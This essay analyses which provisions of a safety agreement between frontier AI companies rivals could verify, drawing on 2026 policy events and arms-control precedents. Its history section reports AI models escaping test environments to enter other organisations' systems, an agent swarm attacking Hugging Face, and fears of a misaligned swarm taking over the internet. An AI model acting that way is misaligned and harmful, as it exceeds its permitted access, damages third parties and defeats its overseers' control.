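# Which Provisions of a Safety Agreement Between AI Companies Rivals Can Check

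## What AI companies might promise each other and what a rival could see

A safety agreement between AI companies is a set of promises about how fast and how carefully each company builds its models. The parties would be frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A promise in the agreement is a provision if it is specific enough for a company to keep or break. An act that breaks a provision is a breach, even if no one notices.

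Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on loses ground and may not make anyone much safer, so each party to an agreement will want to know whether the others are keeping it. Verification means gathering evidence about whether they are. Enforcement, the response to a breach, is a separate problem, because a company can prove that a rival has cheated and still have no way to make it stop.

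### From training run to release

What a rival can see depends mostly on when in a model's life the promise applies.

A developer starts with very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that it owns or rents. "Compute" is the calculation that an AI system uses, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. A training run uses data and compute to produce a model. The model first learns to predict text. In later rounds of reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The training run produces the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

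The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a pathogen, and for alignment, which is roughly whether it does what its developers intend. Around the same time, and sometimes earlier, the company's staff start using it, often to write code or run experiments for the next model. This is called internal deployment, and the company doesn't need to announce it. The last step is release, though the company may never release the model.

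Outsiders can see little of this. They can usually find out that a data centre exists, because it is a big building with a big power supply, but it looks much the same whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Test results stay in the company until it chooses to publish them, typically in a document that accompanies the release. Internal use leaves almost no public trace. Release is the easiest step to see, because people outside the company start to use the model, and rivals can be among the first to open an account.

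Testing sometimes becomes public by accident. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. In the best known, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Outsiders learned about these tests because the models got out of their test environments, and a rival can hardly count on that for verification.

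### How the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers launched a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,134 signatures, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). It soon had 1,171, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories argued that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They wrote that the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

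It was a request, and the signatories did not commit to slowing anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, which the field calls recursive self-improvement. Second, although the attack on Hugging Face did little damage, he feared that in 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He called for pacing rather than a halt, meaning that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators should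 confirm they have.

His plan has three steps, in no strict order:

- Frontier developers let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments and who report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and points to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
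- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with some.

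Amodei acknowledged that coordination between companies raised a legal difficulty. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (xAI has been part of SpaceX since February) and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

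On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the next document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball uses its other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Super intelligence" in the Accord means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

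The Accord runs to two pages, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese developer. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

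1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems that turn up.
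3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the people running the controls, receives their reports and the auditors', and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". He sounded doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

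In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments; tests and audits; embedded evaluators; "speed limits" meant to stop recursive self-improvement from becoming complete; and pacing itself. He also wrote that the Accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That seems to overstate the similarity, because an auditor could assess whether a company's controls work in one visit a year, without the continuing access an employee has. The law looks distant for now, since Trump opposes federal legislation and, as Duball notes, Congress is at an impasse.

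The Accord's four commitments had no dates when the companies signed it, so a company could put them off indefinitely without breaking them. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

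### Who has promised what to whom

Very little of this consists of promises between companies. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is unilateral, so if Anthropic dropped it, no competitor would lose anything it had bargained for. In the Accord, six competitors each made the same promise to a government, and they owe one another only attendance at meetings about standards. Mascellino mentions no term that would free one signatory if another failed to comply. The July letter is a request to a government, and Amodei's November essay is mostly one too, although he lists voluntary steps by Anthropic alongside the proposed law.

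The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 come closest in form to a joint industry declaration. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the signatories, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles grew out of a meeting in Scotland to which King Charles III had invited the companies. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted them. But a commitment to "a human-centred approach" does not specify any act that would break it, so by itself it is not yet a provision.

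The middle part of Amodei's plan, in which rivals accept limits on their own speed because the others accept them too, is missing. The lawsuit gives companies an obvious reason to be cautious about such limits, since a promise to a president is presumably easier to defend in court than a pact between competitors. Even with a waiver, a company would find it hard to accept a limit that costs it money if it could not tell whether the others were keeping theirs.

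### What the provisions might be

The nine possible promises below cover most of what AI companies and their critics mean when they discuss pace and safety. Their wording is illustrative, and nobody has signed them in this form.

| Provision | What a company might promise |
|---|---|
| Capacity cap | To own or rent no more than a stated amount of computing capacity |
| Training-run limit | To spend no more than a stated number of FLOP on any one model |
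| Release timing | Not to release a new model before an agreed date |
| Limit on internal use | To keep a new model away from the company's own research until testing is complete |
| Capability threshold | To add protections, or stop, once a model reaches a stated level of tested ability |
| Safeguard quality | To keep refusals, filters and account bans good enough to withstand a stated kind of attack |
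| Weight security | To protect the model weights against theft by a stated class of attacker |
| Safety staffing | To employ a stated number or share of staff on safety |
| Research plans | To stay out of a line of work, such as fully automated AI research, or to disclose it in advance |

Caps on capacity and training, limits on internal use, and release dates directly affect how fast a company moves. The other provisions mostly concern how carefully it works, though a capability threshold can also slow a company down if it promises to stop on reaching the threshold. Amodei's "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement would probably have to combine several of these provisions, because a company could speed up its research by running a bigger training run, using an existing model more heavily in-house, or changing its research plan without doing either.

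The Accord covers little of this list. Its first layer has companies monitor capabilities, as they would need to under a capability threshold, but it does not set a level that would trigger any action.

### Four grades of checkability

Provisions differ in how good the evidence about them can get, and a scale of four grades is enough to sort them:

1. Openly visible: a breach shows publicly without special effort.
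2. Estimable from outside: a rival can infer compliance from public traces, with a known margin of error.
3. Checkable only with access: someone must see the company's premises, systems or records.
4. Not checkable: no available method gives an outsider reliable evidence, even with access.

The margin of error in grade 2 can hide large breaches. Suppose two companies cap the size of a training run, and each can estimate the other's runs to within a factor of two either way. If the estimate is one and a half times the cap, the true figure could be anywhere from three-quarters of the cap to three times the cap. A rival can be sure of a breach only when its estimate is more than twice the cap, and it is certain to get such an estimate only when the true run is more than four times the cap. The provision may still be worth having, but if the parties ignore the error when they set the cap, they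 will either miss large breaches or spend their time on false alarms.

The scale also leaves out the detection lag, which is the time between a breach and a rival learning of it. The lag might be an hour or a year, and after a year the model in question may be obsolete.

If a company promises not to release a new model before 1 March but starts selling it in February, customers and every rival will know within hours. The promise is therefore grade 1, with almost no lag and little risk of a false alarm. If the wording is loose, a company might give the model to a few dozen chosen customers and call it a preview, or ship it as a minor update to an old one. Careful definitions can prevent most of this. But the promise doesn't cover what the company does with the model before release, so a company that keeps it may still have been using the model for its own research since Christmas.

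A promise to use 20 per cent of compute for safety research sounds just as precise but is far harder to check. A rival may have some idea of a competitor's total capacity, but it cannot see from outside how the company divides it. An evaluator with access could add up the hours from records of which jobs ran on which chips, but would then face disputes over what the 20 per cent is a share of and which jobs count as safety research. If a company uses 60 units of compute to serve customers and 40 for research and training, 20 per cent of the total is 20 units, while 20 per cent of the research and training part is 8. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it is also product work that the company would have done anyway.

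If the parties write down answers to both questions in advance, an evaluator with access can check the promise, which makes it grade 3. If each company labels its own jobs, the same 20 per cent promise is grade 4, because an evaluator can confirm that the labels add up to 20 per cent but still has no reliable evidence of how much safety research the company did.

The Accord's new deadlines also vary in how easily a rival can check them. Anyone can see whether a company has announced a roadmap by 31 December, but only someone inside the company can tell whether minimum internal standards are in place by 31 January. A company that has promised only to "aim to hold" a meeting can skip it and still say, perhaps truthfully, that it kept its promise.

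### Who is looking

The same provision can have different grades for a rival and an official inspector, because a rival cannot demand to see a company's records. A rival knows roughly what a well-informed member of the public knows, plus what its own expertise adds. It can buy access to a released model and test it, read planning documents and job advertisements, and listen to gossip.

A government can see more than a rival can, at least where companies let it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order that lets American security agencies see the models with the strongest hacking abilities before launch, if developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to show them. The agencies have no authority to approve or block a launch. In October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told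 companies to report incidents, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). So officials may learn of a dangerous test result or a runaway agent without the company's competitors finding out.

An invited evaluator probably sees the most. Someone with employee-like access can read records, question staff and watch training as it happens. They could then check, at least in principle, several promises that a rival cannot, such as a limit on internal use.

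But rivals do not automatically learn what the evaluator knows. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board committee. Mascellino describes no way for these reports to reach the other five signatories, who would hear of a breach only if the company, the auditor or the government chose to tell them. An agreement between rivals would need a way to share the findings, even if it revealed only whether a company had complied and protected everything else as a trade secret. It would also need an auditor whom competitors trust, and they have less reason to trust one whom the inspected company chose and pays.

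## Verification methods from arms control and their company equivalents

States that agreed to limit their weapons needed ways to check on rivals they did not trust. Some watched from outside, some exchanged declarations or admitted inspectors, and in at least one important case they arranged no checks. AI companies have a rough equivalent of each approach.

### Watching from outside

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced SALT I in 1972, part of which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each country counted the other's launchers with its own satellites and other intelligence, without sending inspectors to the silos, and both promised not to interfere with the counting or hide launchers.

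In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) compare SALT I with similar but unsuccessful talks about a freeze in 1964. They argue that satellites had improved by SALT I, so each side could check the limit without entering the other's territory. They find the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. Small excesses in tonnage would have escaped notice, but the British Admiralty thought they hardly mattered. The powers never agreed on limits for military aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

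Companies can also monitor rivals from outside, using commercial satellite images to see data centres being built and paid accounts to test released models. A data centre is easy to see, a bit like a battleship, but the work inside it can change purpose unseen, more like aircraft production. Companies can close a competitor's account or forbid competitors to run tests, so an agreement that relies on product testing should ban both, following the SALT promise not to interfere with monitoring.

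### Declarations and data exchange

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so twice a year the two governments exchanged figures on their missiles, bombers and warheads. In between, they sent notices when, for example, a missile moved or left service. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, pick a missile at a declared base and compare what they found with what the other country had declared.

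The spot checks made the figures believable, because a government that lied about one base could not know whether inspectors would go there next. But the checks lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences recounts in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

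For AI companies the equivalent is disclosure, either voluntary or required by law. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives makers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the binding EU AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the models that pose the greatest risks. The table draws on the text of the Californian act in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

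| What the company discloses | Under | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53 | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | SB 53 | The public, at or before release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incidents | SB 53 | The same office; the public gets anonymised yearly totals |
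| Safety framework | EU Code | The AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary only if that helps to reduce risk |
| Safety report on a new model | EU Code | The AI Office before release; the same rule for public summaries |
| Compute and energy used | EU Code | The AI Office, on request |
| Serious incidents | EU Code | The AI Office |

A rival learns much more from the Californian law. It can read another company's definition of dangerous capabilities and a summary of each new model's results against it. The company may black out trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If it makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

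The law requires the least public disclosure about internal use, where an agreement on pace would need it most. It exempts the summaries of internal-use risks from public-records requests. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers amended the bill to remove these summaries from the public disclosures and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company with revenues above $500 million.

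Europe's deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than the 15 days California allows for most of them, though California requires a report within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the European deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. But a competitor learns of a European incident only if the company or the authorities choose to disclose it.

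SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a published framework more weight than a blog post. Without spot checks, though, someone has to discover the falsehood another way, perhaps from an employee's report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. In Europe, the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or recall it apply from 2 August 2026. They allow the AI Office to do something like a New START spot check, which a rival company has no power to do.

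### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were fairly small, and their launchers could move at night, so satellites would have missed some. The United States at first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. Its officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could learn about American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes under the same rule, and decided they could not accept their own proposal.

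The final arrangement was narrower. According to Coe and Vaynman, the American negotiators asked for access to only one production plant and devised a sensor for its exit. The sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles also made there. American inspectors monitored the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors monitored one in Utah. The Americans understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the arrangement was good enough.

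The company equivalent is an evaluator on the premises. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have employee-like access, which is closer to "anytime anywhere" inspections than to a sensor at the gate. A company that found this too intrusive could offer narrower access, such as a count of the FLOP each job used, without revealing the code.

### Promises without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors or routine verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then built up a huge secret programme. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned much of the detail only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, more than 15 years after the Soviet Union signed. Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

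In the 1990s, governments began to negotiate inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought the inspections would catch few cheaters and might expose American companies' business secrets.

Companies make this kind of promise when they sign something like the Dumfries House Principles. A pledge without verification can still do some good. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention have probably kept it, many because they never wanted biological weapons. But such a pledge gives a rival hardly any new reason to slow down.

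### The Threshold Test Ban and its disputed measurements

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It is the closest precedent for a cap on the size of training runs, because each side had to estimate the yield of the other's tests from a distance.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the fullest account here, but it is not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped set up seismic stations around a Soviet test site and had gone to court to obtain test data. However, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached much the same view in 1988 on the central technical question.

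Verification had little to do with the choice of limit. The American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150, which would interfere less with the American weapons programme. Because weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two sides allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, in what became known as the "whoops" clause.

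Seismic stations around the world recorded the waves from each explosion. Analysts averaged the readings into a magnitude, M, and converted it into a yield in kilotons, q, with a formula:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

A and B came from past tests of known yield in Nevada and at a French site in the Sahara. The bias correction allowed for differences in geology. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. The Americans had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

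The estimates also had random errors, which officials described as a factor-of-two uncertainty. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted this because they reasoned that seismic stations would detect a sustained programme of larger tests, and that a single test that went undetected would bring little military advantage.

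Both countries began to observe the limit in 1976, and the US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately. In 1977, the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Legal tests near the limit could therefore look like breaches. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

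The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit as fact and criticised the treaty for lacking verification guarantees. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed overestimates of Soviet yields on a failure to account properly for geology. The evidence favours Evernden and Marsh. After correcting for the best estimate of this bias, a few Soviet tests still come out above the limit, but no more than random scatter would produce. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit.

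Some officials also treated the whole margin of error as room for cheating. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would appear to be within the 150-kiloton limit less than one time in 40, and that the error could just as easily push the estimate above 600. They are right, but a government that wants to avoid false accusations cannot object to every reading of 151. If it waits for a reading above 300, a 300-kiloton test will go unchallenged half the time. Five such tests would all go unchallenged only about 3 per cent of the time, provided that the errors are random and independent.

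To correct the bias, the treaty required the two countries to exchange technical data once it was ratified, including the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area. But some senators doubted the measurements, the United States did not ratify the treaty, and the exchange, which might have settled their doubts, did not take place until June 1988.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. The administration expected it to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988, the two countries carried out a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each set off one explosion at its own test site with scientists from the other side present. CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, according to a *Washington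 Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The State Department declared that the test had conformed to the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismic stations had put the explosion at 140 kilotons, using the approach American specialists had dismissed as unreliable.

A method with a 30 per cent error will sometimes put a legal test at 160 kilotons, above the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150, so such a reading did not have to mean cheating. The treaty was finally ratified on 11 December 1990, with a protocol that used both seismic and hydrodynamic measurement and an exchange of data, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

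A limit on training runs could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rival estimates FLOP by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed that the chips reach. It assumes 40 per cent for the last figure because its own engineers achieve that. If the other company achieves only 30 per cent, the rival will overestimate every run by a third, and a run at 90 per cent of the cap will appear to be at 120 per cent. Watching more runs won't help, because the error is the same each time.

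The companies could deal with much of this before any dispute by disclosing the true figures for a couple of past models, so that rivals could calibrate their methods. Combining independent estimates would also reduce random error. Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. The agreement should set how far above the cap an estimate must be before a rival may complain, and specify which records the accused company must then open.

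Rivals probably should not interpret the readings themselves. Van der Vink and Paine trace the long dispute over whether the treaty was verifiable to a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged the question also opposed further limits on testing. A company that disliked a cap could similarly exaggerate the uncertainty in the readings to get out of it.

### When an inspection reveals too much

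States rarely let in inspectors who could settle such doubts. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains an advantage in a war or an arms race.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state still detects the attempt with probability τ. S is what the agreement saves by avoiding conflict or an arms race, and so the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with its position after punishment. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, an agreement can keep it honest only if:

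[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

With the invented figures S = 20, G = 100, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the chance of detection, τ, must be at least 0.39. If λ rises to 0.15, τ must be at least 0.65, because a secret effort that is more likely to succeed quickly needs closer monitoring.

Too much openness can also undermine an agreement, because the monitoring state then gains more from exploiting what it has learned than from complying. If deterring cheating requires that much openness, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would gain from one.

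Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

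Verification can expose an AI company's commercial secrets. To prove that a training run stayed under a limit, a developer might have to show logs that also reveal the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of each stage, all of which a competitor would want to know. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) describes the ideal scheme as one that lets a party confirm that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets.

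How much confidential information an inspection reveals depends on the provision. An inspector can count the chips in a building and learn little about how the company trains its models. Promises about research plans are much harder to check, because the inspector has to see the secret plans themselves.

The trade-off is probably milder for companies than for states. A chief executive who accepts inspections does not risk being overthrown by a foreign power, and a court can award damages if an auditor leaks information. Companies already show their books to outside accountants. So one remedy that Coe and Vaynman suggest, a third party who reports only whether the other side is complying, looks more practical between companies than between states. Still, an evaluator might later join a competitor, and a few months' lead in training methods could be worth more than any damages.

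Some of the resistance to inspections may come from a desire to hide poor work rather than valuable secrets. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. A company might likewise want to hide how limited its safety testing is, but there is no reason for an agreement to protect that kind of secrecy.

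Coe and Vaynman think domestic disputes over arms control result mostly from the trade-off between transparency and security. The Threshold Test Ban doesn't fit this explanation very well. Seismic stations measured Soviet tests fairly accurately without exposing much else, but the American government still called them inadequate. Van der Vink and Paine say it did so because it wanted to keep testing. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that adversaries must be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Likewise, a company that does not want to slow down can find fault with any verification method.

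### Where companies differ from states

AI companies can buy and examine each other's products, whereas the Pentagon could not do this with Soviet missiles. A rival can learn about the finished model this way, but not about how it was made or about the models a company keeps in-house.

In most other ways companies see less than states do, because they have no intelligence services. They cannot legally tap a competitor's phones, bribe its engineers or steal its trade secrets. They do learn about rivals from staff who change jobs, which happens far more often than defections did in the Cold War, though confidentiality agreements limit what those people may disclose.

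Unlike states, companies have no sovereign right to refuse a regulator. When Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process, the United States had no authority above both countries to appeal to. A developer can leave a voluntary agreement just as easily, but it cannot exempt itself from SB 53 or the EU AI Act where they apply. States have mostly been able to force inspections on one another only after winning a war, as the Allies did with Germany after 1918. Companies that want their rivals inspected can ask a legislature to require inspections and to let the regulator share the results with them.

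## When a visible promise enforces itself

Without a regulator behind their agreement, companies cannot fine each other, so the most obvious penalty for a breach is that the others stop keeping the promise too. A provision is self-enforcing if every company keeps it out of self-interest, knowing that its rivals would see a breach and respond this way.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the pressure on companies not to slow down alone to the prisoner's dilemma. If companies chose only once whether to slow down, each would do better by carrying on, whatever the others did. But they face the same rivals every quarter, so a company that cheats now may end up worse off later.

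### The basic condition

Suppose several companies have agreed on a limit and check on each other once a quarter. Four quantities decide whether a company keeps to it (Coe and Vaynman use some of the same letters for other things):

- g is what the company gains in each quarter in which it breaches the limit.
- q is the chance that the others detect the breach in any one quarter.
- L is what the company loses per quarter once they have detected it. They drop the limit for good, and from the next quarter on it has to compete with rivals who no longer hold back.
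- d, the discount factor, is the value today of receiving 1 next quarter. It is below 1 because companies prefer money sooner, and because the agreement might end anyway.

A loss of L in every quarter from the next one on is worth dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which adds up to dL/(1 − d). One quarter of cheating brings g for certain and this loss with probability q. So the company complies if q·dL/(1 − d) is at least g, or:

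d·q·L ≥ (1 − d)·g

The same condition applies to a plan to cheat every quarter until caught, because a company that cheats undetected faces the same choice the next quarter.

If d = 0.9, g = 3 and L = 1, the permanent loss is worth 9 today, three times the gain from one quarter of cheating, so q must be at least one third for the promise to hold. If rivals are certain to notice a breach, as they nearly are with an early product release, the promise holds even when the gain is three times as large.

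These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones, but we have some hints about what g and L consist of. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20 per cent extra compute. A company that had promised such monitoring and quietly switched it off would get that compute back.

L can include lost recruits and customers as well as the response of rivals. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. This is weak evidence because he is defending his own company's strategy, but a company caught breaking a public promise would probably lose some recruits and customers. If those losses doubled L in the example, q would need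 to be only one sixth.

A promise can also survive with much less visibility if a company gains little by breaking it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants a general waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Suppose that ignoring a 14-day wait gains a company 0.3 per quarter, and that this gain is proportional to the length of the wait. Then q must be only about 3 per cent for a 14-day wait, but between 14 and 21 per cent for a wait of 60 to 90 days. An agreement on something hard to see might therefore do best to start with a small commitment.

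### False alarms

So far, rivals have responded only to real breaches. Now suppose that each quarter there is also a chance f that the evidence points to a breach by a company that kept its promise, and that the others then drop the limit anyway.

This weakens the deterrent in two ways. Cheating now raises the chance of collapse only from f to q, since an honest company runs some risk too. And an agreement that may collapse by mistake is worth less, so a cheat has less to lose. The value at stake falls from L/(1 − d) to L/(1 − d + d·f), and the condition becomes:

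d(q − f)L ≥ (1 − d + d·f)g

With f = 0.1 and the other figures as before, the value at stake falls from 10 to about 5.3, and the required q rises from 33 to about 73 per cent. If f is more than one sixth, even certain detection is not enough. With f = 0.1, a false alarm ends the agreement after ten quarters on average, even if nobody cheats.

If the companies wait until they are sure before they respond, they will usually need more than one suspicious sign. Suppose a company cheats in 10 quarters out of 100, its rivals detect 60 per cent of breaches, and false alarms occur in 10 per cent of honest quarters. The 10 dishonest quarters produce 6 alarms and the 90 honest ones produce 9. Only 6 of the 15 alarms are real, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 40 per cent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which combines how likely something was beforehand with how strongly the new evidence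 points to it.

A second sign raises the chance to 80 per cent if it is independent of the first. If both rest on the same wrong assumption, as the American yield estimates did when they ignored Soviet geology, the second adds almost nothing.

Several independent methods together can support an agreement that none of them could support alone. A method with 60 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms falls well short of the 73 per cent detection that the example requires. But if the companies have three such methods and respond only when at least two indicate a breach, they detect about 65 per cent of breaches, with false alarms in only 2.8 per cent of honest quarters. At that false-alarm rate, the detection rate q needs to be only about 45 per cent, so the agreement holds. Responding to an alarm from any one method would catch more breaches, but the agreement would fail because of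 the extra false alarms.

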